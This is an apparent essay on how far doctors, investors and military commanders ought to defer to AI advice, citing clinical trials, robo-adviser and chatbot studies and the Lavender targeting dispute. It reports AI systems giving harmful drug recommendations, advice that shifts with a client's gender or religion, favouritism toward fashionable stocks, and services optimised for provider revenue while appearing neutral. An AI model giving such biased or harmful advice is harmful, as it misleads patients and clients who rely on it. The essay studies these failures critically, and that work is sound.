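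Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have shown up within two years. Some may be slow-growing cancers caught early, and others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it shows that the AI helps radiologists form accurate beliefs, but not yet that it helps women live longer.

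MASAI also tested a limited form of delegation, since the AI determined how many radiologists looked at each scan. It didn't test letting the AI clear women by itself. An earlier trial on diabetic eye disease came closer to that. In 900 people with diabetes, an AI working without a specialist detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The trial tested whether the AI's verdicts were correct, which is again a question of belief, but a clinic that acts on them has delegated the decision about whom to refer.

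Colonoscopy is a simpler case, because the AI only gives the doctor information. In a trial with 685 patients, an AI pointed out possible growths during the procedure, and the doctor could look at each one and judge it herself. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with the AI, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people got cancer.

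#### Diagnosing and treating

Language models have helped doctors less than the models' own scores would suggest. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested diagnostic reasoning, so it is mainly about what to believe, and the doctors could have done much better by deferring to GPT-4. But written cases give an AI all the relevant facts in order, which a real patient won't. GPT-4 may help more with decisions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4's help reduced the risk of harm from doctors' decisions on complex cases.

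The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training. Penda's system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit. Green means it has no concerns, yellow means it has advice that the clinician may ignore, and red means the clinician must read and acknowledge the alert before continuing.

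At first, Penda's system showed a red alert whenever the patient's history was incomplete. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) say in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that these alerts weren't unreasonable, but that following them all would have changed the clinics' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still triggered a red alert. As in breast screening, the threshold depends on how bad a missed problem is compared with an unnecessary interruption.

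Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI system. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In that group, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

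*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients did better. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with AI did write better notes and record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

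This trial measured what clinicians did and how their patients fared, while the earlier study mostly measured what clinicians wrote down. At least two things may explain why their results differ. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also often didn't do what the AI advised. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases.

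#### Following wrong advice

Doctors can also follow an AI when they shouldn't. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics in which an AI gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often for unsuitable drugs. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice 59% of the time. Follow-up found that it harmed no patients. Clinicians in the randomised trial fully or partly followed 77% of red alerts, nearly all of which were sound. The two studies counted cases differently, but the comparison suggests that clinicians are only somewhat better than chance at telling bad advice from good.

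In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), researchers gave 46 doctors 16 questions each, along with a language model's answers. They didn't tell the doctors that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model improved accuracy overall, but doctors also relied on it when it was wrong. Doctors who simply followed a model that is right more often than they are would show both results, because they would gain more right answers than they lost.

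These experiments mostly measure answers to questions, so they test belief, whereas the Kenyan figures measure what clinicians did. Training may not prevent doctors from being misled. Sánchez describes another trial in which incorrect advice misled doctors who had taken a course on AI.

#### Patients on their own

Members of the public may find it even harder to get good advice from an accurate system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the problem might be and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

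| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The study tested both what people believed and what they would do, though only for imaginary illnesses. On their own, the chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition but were wrong about what to do in over 40% of cases, so someone who checked only the diagnoses would have greatly overrated the advice.

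The chatbots, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that a worried person leaves out. But a higher score on medical questions wouldn't prove this, since the older models already scored well when tested alone.

### What should a doctor do when she disagrees?

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", in which an AI gives the second opinion that another doctor would otherwise give. The doctor in charge can go ahead if the AI agrees with her, but asks a human colleague if it disagrees. People therefore remain responsible for settling the hard cases, and colleagues spend time only on those.

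In the earlier example, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the rule would call in a colleague for each of these. Suppose the colleague is also right 70% of the time, independently of both. If the colleague sides with the AI, the AI is right 90% of the time. If the colleague sides with the doctor, the AI is still right 62% of the time, so the two doctors would usually be wrong to outvote it.

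With these doctors, a majority vote makes sense only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. In practice the limit is probably lower, because two doctors with similar training tend to make similar errors. The colleague's opinion is therefore useful evidence, but it shouldn't automatically settle the matter.

A hospital also needs to know the AI's record with its own patients. Sánchez reports that outside researchers tested a widely used system for predicting sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor who assumed the system was right 90% of the time would defer to it far too much.

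A doctor can often look for new evidence before deciding whom to believe. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, examined an infant with a stethoscope after an AI alert and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The alert gave her a reason to check, and she could hear the sound herself, so she didn't have to choose between the AI's judgement and her own.

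When a doctor and a medical AI disagree about treatment, the doctor should first find out why. If they have different estimates of how well a drug works, a colleague or another test may help. If they agree on the estimates but weigh the side effects differently, a second specialist can't settle the disagreement, and the doctor should ask the patient how much the side effects matter to them.

### How does the law reward following the AI?

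Doctors also have to consider what happens if a patient sues. In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether the doctor met the standard of competent practice, so she is legally safest doing what other doctors would do, and this can make her ignore good advice. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose that harms 5% of patients, while the standard dose harms 8%. She expects to lose a lawsuit in half of the cases where the unusual dose causes harm, but in only one in twenty where the standard dose does. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is therefore 2.5% if she follows the AI and 0.4% if she doesn't, so she would protect herself by giving the dose that is worse for her patients.

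Jurors may be more tolerant than this of doctors who follow AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients were harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage. But participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors would also hear expert witnesses argue about what competent doctors do.

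The pressure could reverse as medical AI becomes normal. Like the emergency worker who follows a flag to protect herself, a doctor might follow an alert she believes is wrong if the records would show she dismissed it. A court could reduce this pressure by asking whether her reasons were good when she made the decision, rather than whether she agreed with the software.

Patients can sometimes claim against the manufacturer too. Under a revised EU directive that member states must apply from December 2026, software counts as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective system won't have to prove that anyone was negligent. But one wrong diagnosis doesn't make a system defective, since even an excellent AI will sometimes be wrong. Patients who act on a chatbot's advice without seeing a doctor may have nobody to claim against, because chatbot providers commonly tell users in their terms not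 to rely on the answers as medical advice.

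## How far should investors follow an AI financial adviser?

A robo-adviser is software that chooses investments for a client from her answers to an online questionnaire. The questions usually cover her age, her savings, when she will need the money and how she feels about losses. The software turns her answers into a risk score, combines it with forecasts for different investments, and picks a mix of funds. Most robo-advisers then trade on the client's account to keep to that mix, so she has delegated the decision to them. People also ask general chatbots for investment advice and place any trades themselves. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use language models for financial guidance.

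### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

The standard formula for how much of a client's money to put in stocks is:

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks are likely to earn each year than a safe asset such as government bonds. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely returns vary from year to year. Both the expected excess return and the variance are forecasts. Risk aversion describes the client, and the higher it is, the more return she needs to accept a given amount of variation.

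The formula assumes that a portfolio's value to the client is its expected excess return minus half her risk aversion times its variance. Doubling the share of her portfolio in stocks doubles the expected excess return but quadruples the variance, so beyond some point adding more stocks makes her worse off.

Suppose an adviser forecasts an excess return of 5% and volatility of 18%. A client with a risk aversion of 2 should put about 77% of her money in stocks (0.05 / (2 × 0.18²)), and a client with a risk aversion of 5 about 31%. The table shows each portfolio's value to each client as a guaranteed extra return per year.

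| Client's risk aversion | 77% in stocks | 31% in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.9% | +1.2% |
| 5 | −1.0% | +0.8% |

The clients can accept the same forecast and still need very different portfolios. Giving the cautious client the bolder client's portfolio costs her about 1.7 points a year and leaves her worse off than if she had never bought stocks. The opposite mistake costs the bolder client only 0.7 points. Under this formula, anyone who holds more than twice her ideal share of stocks would do better with none.

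The forecast is also less reliable than a surgeon's estimate of the chance of a cure, because the surgeon can draw on thousands of separate patients, while the adviser has only one history of the stock market. With volatility of 18%, even 50 years of returns leave a margin of error of about 5 points on either side of the average. If the true excess return is 3%, the ideal shares fall to 46% and 19%. A client may accept the adviser's forecast because she has nothing better, but she shouldn't treat 77% as a precise answer.

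### Can a questionnaire measure risk aversion?

People often give different answers when asked about risk again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They chose from four answers, and 41% chose a different one the second time. The 2008 financial crisis may have changed some minds, although the average answer barely moved. In a separate study with no crisis, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a 0–10 scale within six months.

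An adviser should therefore give one answer only limited weight. In the American survey, the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and income already predicted 21% of the variation in answers. Bakshi and colleagues apply a standard correction for unreliable measurements:

weight on the answer = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = about 0.33

If a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser should move its estimate of her attitude by a third of a level. This calculation treats every change in answers as noise, so the fraction should be higher if some people really did change their minds.

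Bakshi and colleagues then gave seven recent language models the details of 800 of these households, changing only the risk answer. When a household's answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating a question with the same answer moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers estimate that the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as the answer's reliability justified, though this depends on an assumption about each model's standard for how risk attitude should affect advice.

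Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also had the worrying effect of raising the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. The higher share corrects the mistake of a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides a client who meant what she said, and a single answer can't show which has happened.

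Asking the client works much better. In a scripted test, the client's answer differed from her previous one by one level. This moved the models' advice by an average of 33.5 points when they advised immediately, but by only 1.9 points when the client first explained that she had picked the wrong answer. The models still responded fully when clients said the change was deliberate. Real clients will often reply less clearly, but asking one follow-up question still seems better than guessing at their values.

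### Who has gained from robo-advice?

Robo-advisers have helped investors most with diversification, and its benefit hardly depends on the client's values. Suppose a client moves from a few stocks with a volatility of 30% to a fund with a volatility of 18%, and the expected excess return stays at 5%. If she invests the share of her wealth that is ideal for her in each case, investing becomes worth 2.8 times as much to her, whether her risk aversion is 2 or 5.

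In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied investors who adopted a robo-adviser. The tool was used at a brokerage in India, according to *Automated Financial Management*. They found that investors who had held fewer than five stocks had less volatile portfolios and better returns afterwards. Those who had held more than ten traded more after adopting it, with no effect on their average performance. The tool also reduced some common errors among all the investors, such as chasing trends and selling winners too early while holding on to losers.

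A client with three stocks therefore has a good reason to follow this kind of adviser, while someone who already owns a broad fund has much less to gain. Those who adopted it were more active investors and had more money than those who didn't, so the results might not carry over to beginners. But Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, found broadly similar benefits among people who had managed their own investments before joining a large American robo-adviser. These customers moved into index funds, which track a whole market, paid lower fees and earned higher returns for the risk they took.

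### How good is chatbots' financial advice?

Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get financial advice. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated the results of following its advice for life. Almost everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and invest in diversified funds, with less in stocks as they got older. Most people would come closer to what economic theory recommends than they do now.

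The advice was weaker on details. GPT-5.2's recommendations relied on round numbers and simple rules, and included sharp spending cuts for people who had lost their jobs, even when their savings made this unnecessary. A more structured prompt that asked for lifetime planning reduced some of these problems, but few people write prompts like that.

The model recommended fewer stocks in reply to women's prompts than to men's, and following its advice to men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than following its advice to women. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that didn't mention gender. They found that about two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds came from what people wrote, and one-third from the model responding differently to otherwise identical prompts. The larger part could be a sensible response to a woman's values, since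 someone who writes more cautiously may want a more cautious portfolio, but the smaller part is much harder to defend.

Human advisers bring their own values too. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises a study in which 190 professionals and nine language models each recommended portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The professionals showed signs of projecting their own investment preferences onto clients. Most of the models gave more cautious advice than the professionals and tailored it less to each client, though some newer models recommended more risk.

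| Investing £100,000 for 20 years | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Average human recommendation, no fee | £230,700 |
| Average human recommendation, 1% annual fee | £190,300 |
| Most cautious AI recommendation, no fee | £189,100 |

The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, so even a risk-averse client might regret it. But the professionals' typical fee wiped out almost all of their advantage. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes human advice as costly, biased and skewed towards the wealthy. For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no adviser.

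#### Fitting the client

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investments, then worked out which client details best predicted the recommendations. For most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of details.

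The textbook formula would do no better on this test, because once the forecasts are fixed, its answer depends only on the client's risk aversion. But a client's willingness to take risks isn't the same as her ability to bear losses. The singer might say she enjoys financial risk, but she could suddenly lose her voice and her income, or need her savings next year for a house. An adviser who considered only what she said would put too much of her money in stocks.

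#### Favouring particular investments

A model can also have its own investment biases. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT answered risk questions like a moderately aggressive investor by default, while Llama was more cautious. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) warns that a model's preference for technology stocks, for example, could override a firm's decision to invest in energy. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models tend to favour well-known companies and fashionable sectors, probably because these appear often in their training data.

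Even the religion assigned to an AI adviser can affect its advice. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), researchers told ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the religion of both the adviser and the client. Clients with no religion often got advice framed in terms of the adviser's faith. These biases can all occur without anyone paying for a recommendation, so a client who checks only for sponsorship could miss them.

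### When does information become advice?

Regulators usually expect more of an adviser who recommends an investment than of one who explains how it works. In the United States, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Registered investment advisers, including robo-advisers, owe clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. A recommendation must also be suitable, which Ross and Lo take to mean that it reflects the client's age, income, timescale, need for ready cash and risk tolerance.

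In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed stricter rules for firms that use AI and similar technology with investors. Firms would have had to evaluate their conflicts of interest (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to prevent firms from using the technology to influence investors for the firm's benefit and at the investor's expense. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise such conflicts, not just disclose them, which makes sense given how poorly disclosure worked in the coin-jar experiments.

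The industry group IRI opposed the proposal, fearing that the broad requirements would discourage innovation and make it harder to serve clients, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Any future action would require a new proposal, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). The older duties still apply to brokers and advisers.

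British law divides the step from information to advice into stages, which Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) sets out.

| Service | What the client gets |
|---|---|
| Education | An explanation of how something works, such as a pension |
| Guidance | Help understanding her options, without a suggestion |
| Targeted support | A ready-made suggestion for people in similar circumstances |
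| Advice | A personal recommendation |

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), finalised its rules for targeted support in March 2026 and introduced it in April, according to Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* (2026). Targeted support is for people who can't afford full advice. Only authorised firms may offer it, but they don't have to assess whether a suggestion suits each client, according to JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support*. They do need reasonable grounds to expect that the suggestion will leave the group it is meant for better off than no support would.

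A suggestion can help a group while harming some of its members. Suppose a firm suggests 51% in stocks, the ideal share for someone with a risk aversion of 3. A member whose risk aversion is above 6 would do better with no stocks. CMS's *Targeted support* notes that the firm must not proceed if it knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable for her, for example because of information she has volunteered. But she may not realise what she needs to volunteer. The accountancy firm PwC says the FCA dropped a requirement for firms to disclose how they are paid for the service.

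### Where do general chatbots stand?

A chatbot can explain pensions, lay out a client's options and tell her what to do in one conversation. Hassans points out that a regulated firm giving the same answer could well be giving advice, and would then have to assess suitability, keep records and offer a way to complain. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose chatbots aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, thinks that position deserves serious scrutiny. One open question is whether a chatbot's developer gives financial advice "by way of business" if it didn't set out to give any.

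The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026), which examined how AI could change retail finance, recommended that the FCA look within three to six months at how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt. It didn't propose regulating the models now. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the head of the FCA told MPs in October that the regulatory boundary may eventually have to move. He treated this as a question for Parliament and society, and didn't ask for new powers. A week later, another FCA official said the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

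The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that, for now, the FCA wants AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers. Regulated firms that use AI remain responsible for what happens to their customers, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). A client's protection therefore depends on who provides the AI, even if the advice is identical.

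Many people overestimate their protection when they follow AI financial advice. LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'* describes an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. Of those surveyed, 44% believed that the FCA regulates AI-generated financial information, nearly a third mistakenly expected compensation if the advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based on AI information alone. A disclaimer might correct the mistake about compensation, but it wouldn't help investors judge whether the advice is good.

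### Can a duty of loyalty replace checking?

Most clients can't judge an adviser by their returns. The 1% annual fee in the King's College figures costs a client about £40,000 over 20 years. But with volatility of 18%, luck can easily move her average annual return over that period by 4 percentage points in either direction. If her adviser secretly steered her into worse funds that cost her 1% a year, she couldn't tell from her results. She could compare them with a similar index fund, but she would have to know which one to use.

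A duty of loyalty is supposed to bring an adviser's aims closer to the investor's. It can protect her even if she never discovers a breach, because a regulator or court can act for her. How much it helps depends on enforcement. If steering a client against her interests earns a firm £200 and regulators catch one case in 20, the penalty for each case they catch must exceed £4,000 to make steering unprofitable. Regulators may catch more cases with AI than with human advisers, because an AI system's conflicts of interest are easier to test for.

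Loyalty doesn't make an adviser accurate. If a perfectly loyal adviser thinks the singer's risk aversion is 2 when it is really 5, it will put 77% of her savings in stocks and leave her worse off than if she had held only cash. She also needs the adviser to be careful in making forecasts and finding out what she wants. When her answers conflict, a loyal and careful adviser would ask her which one she meant.

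It seems reasonable for her to follow a recommendation she can't check if both duties apply, someone enforces them, and she can get compensation. She has evidence about the rules the adviser works under, even if she has none about this recommendation. As Darwall's example of the pension expert showed, the adviser's duties don't give it authority over her, so she remains free to ignore the recommendation.

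A British user of a general chatbot has none of these protections when she acts on its investment advice, but she still has reason to consider it. *The Mills Review* says only 9% of people in Britain receive financial advice each year. Among those with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% keep all or most of it in cash. For a cautious client with a risk aversion of 5, putting any share below about 62% in stocks is better than holding only cash under the formula's forecasts, so the chatbot could get her ideal share badly wrong and still help her. This assumes that she holds a diversified fund, can leave the money invested and doesn't have expensive debts to pay off first.

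An investor has fairly good reason to follow a chatbot that tells her to replace three stocks with a cheap, broad fund. She has less reason to let it decide exactly how much to invest, and less still to let an AI agent trade for her. *The Mills Review* warns that an AI service can look neutral while its provider optimises it for revenue, and that people who only approve an agent's decisions may be less likely to notice poor treatment.

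### What happens when many clients follow one system?

Advice that is reasonable for each client can cause trouble when millions of people follow it at once. Suppose stock prices fall and a widely used adviser raises its volatility forecast from 18% to 25%. Under the formula, the bolder client's recommended share in stocks falls from 77% to 40%, and the cautious client's falls from 31% to 16%. Both cuts are 48%, because a higher forecast reduces everyone's ideal share by the same proportion, so differences in the clients' values don't spread out the selling. The selling could then push prices down further and raise volatility again.

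A different shared rule could steady the market. If clients keep a fixed 60% of their portfolios in stocks and stock prices fall by 20%, stocks drop to about 55% of each portfolio, and clients have to buy more to get back to 60%. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly let portfolios drift with the market, which would neither add to the selling nor offset it.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots push clients towards the same investments. Ross and Lo scored the similarity of different clients' portfolios from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). GPT-5.4's portfolios scored 0.36 without web search and 0.43 with it, perhaps because searching led it to the same current products for everyone. *Exposing Product Bias* describes a possible feedback loop in which recommendations bring a company more investment and attention, which make models more likely to recommend it. These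 studies looked at recommendations, not market prices, so they don't show that chatbots have moved a market.

Human advisers can follow the crowd too. Using several AI providers would give some protection if their errors differed, but all seven models in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues reacted strongly to the same risk answer. A client who gets the same recommendation from a second chatbot therefore shouldn't count it as fully independent confirmation. No single client can fix the wider problem, because her trades are too small to matter. The FCA expects the firms it regulates to understand how far they rely on a single model, but a regulator would also need to know how many people follow the general chatbots it doesn't regulate.

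## How far should commanders follow an AI decision support system?

A military decision support system collects information for commanders and often suggests how to act on it, while a person formally makes the decision. Unlike an investor, who mostly harms herself by following bad advice, a commander who follows bad advice about a target can kill people who never agreed to rely on the system.

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It combines drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Users can identify targets, compare possible responses and track the results on a single screen, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Other products plan whole campaigns. In Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every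 munition count* (2026), Smack Technologies says its program Omega plans which targets to strike over a month or two, and in what order. It also gives commanders several options, with the pros and cons of each.

A map of enemy positions is mostly information. A target list also depends on someone's view of what counts as a target, and a campaign plan depends on what the commander wants to achieve and which losses she will accept. Omega's co-founder says its plans look like the work of a human staff. This resemblance could make it harder for the commander to notice assumptions that nobody on her staff has made.

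### What does the law ask a commander to judge?

The main rules on targeting come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty had 169 member states by 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publication that contains its text. The United States and Israel haven't joined, but both accept the basic duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm.

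Under the treaty, commanders may attack only fighters, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

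| Question | Kind of question | What software could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is at this location? | Factual | Matching of images and signals |
| Is it a military objective? | Mostly factual, but the law defines the category | Evidence of how people use the place |
| How many civilians would an attack harm? | A forecast | Estimates of who is nearby and how far a blast would reach |
| How much would the attack help? | A forecast that depends on the commander's plan | Comparison with other targets |
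| Would the harm be excessive? | A judgement of value and law | The estimates above, but not the answer |

The treaty does not specify how much military advantage would justify a given loss of civilian life, so two commanders who accept the same forecasts could still disagree about whether to attack.

Factual mistakes also affect value judgements. Suppose a strike on one man would kill two bystanders. If he is 95% likely to be a fighter, the commander should expect about 2.2 civilian deaths for each fighter killed (2.05 / 0.95). If he is only 22% likely to be one, she should expect about 13 (2.78 / 0.22). Proportionality isn't just a ratio, and the rule about doubt should prevent the second strike anyway. But she can't tell the two strikes apart if she is told only "target confirmed".

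Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to do it, so a machine could eventually do it as well as a person can. This is plausible for verifying a target. But a system that decides whether harm is excessive needs a standard, and if that standard is a number in the software, whoever chose the number has made the judgement in advance for every strike.

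How much a commander should check also depends on the strike. *Principle of precautions*, published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, states the general rule that greater risk to civilians requires greater care. A match between a satellite image and a known type of tank might be enough in an empty desert, but not in a street full of flats.

### What happened with Lavender?

The best-known dispute over AI targeting concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence sources told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (+972, *‘Lavender’*, April 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that the system scored people from 1 to 100, and that the sources described it as 90% accurate.

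The sources also said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male.

The Israeli military denied much of this. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it doesn't use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems only help analysts gather and study intelligence. The Conversation reports that the military also said analysts must independently verify each target.

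Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the two accounts are partly compatible. A system can collect data about people, as the military says, and still produce what officers treat as a list of targets. The important question is what the analysts did next. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) think the story about seconds spent on each target was probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they suggest that the outcomes reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

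If officers rushed, they deferred too much to the system. If they carefully followed rules that accepted weak evidence, the commanders who set those rules are at fault, and the officers' care offers little reassurance.

#### Why "90% accurate" isn't enough information

Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 adults in an area are fighters. A system marks 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 10% of everyone else. It classifies 90% of people correctly, but a system that marked nobody would classify 97% correctly. The first system marks 2,700 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so only about 22% of the people it marks are fighters. Because fighters are rare, a small error rate among civilians produces a large number of mistakes.

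These numbers are invented and are not estimates of Lavender's real error rate. If the 90% figure came from checking a sample of people whom Lavender had already marked, then nine in ten were correctly marked, which would still leave about 3,700 of the 37,000 wrongly marked. The figure would also depend on the checkers' definition of correct, since an army could include people who only drive or cook for a militant group. A commander who hears "90% accurate" should ask which people the figure covers and who decided which answers were right.

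A score from 1 to 100 also needs a threshold. The next table uses the same invented population and varies the minimum score the army requires.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of marked people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,500 | 194 | 89% |
| Medium | 2,250 | 1,940 | 54% |
| Low | 2,700 | 9,700 | 22% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 1,200 fighters and about 9,500 civilians, so only 11% of the people added are fighters. An army under pressure to find more targets could lower the threshold without altering the software, and an officer who had learned to trust the system at the high threshold might not realise that its record no longer applies.

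Human review can correct many of these errors, but only if the reviewer has evidence that distinguishes fighters from civilians. Suppose all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly marked civilians are women. Checking that each person is male would raise the share of fighters at the low threshold from 22% to 36%. A review that uses evidence the system didn't have, and approves 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians, would raise the share to about 71%. If the reviewer looks at the same phone records as the system, the improvement could be much smaller, because she may make the same mistakes.

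Proper review takes time. Fifty analysts working ten-hour days could get through 37,000 names in half a day if they spent 20 seconds on each name, but they would need 37 days if they spent half an hour on each.

### Do soldiers trust automated systems too much or too little?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in the system that tells friend from foe. They also blame the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. This practice was more dangerous because allied aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a very low rate of false alarms was likely to lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down eventually.

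Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, made by the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

A commander could have avoided both mistakes by trusting the system more readily when its output supports holding fire than when it supports shooting. Suppose that shooting down an airliner is 50 times as bad as failing to stop an attack. She should then fire only if she is more than 98% sure that the aircraft is hostile. If the system gives a 5% chance that the aircraft is an airliner, she should hold fire, even though the aircraft is 95% likely to be hostile. This rule works less well against an incoming missile, because waiting could kill the people she is defending. It works best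 for planned strikes, which she can usually carry out later.

#### An experiment with aircraft

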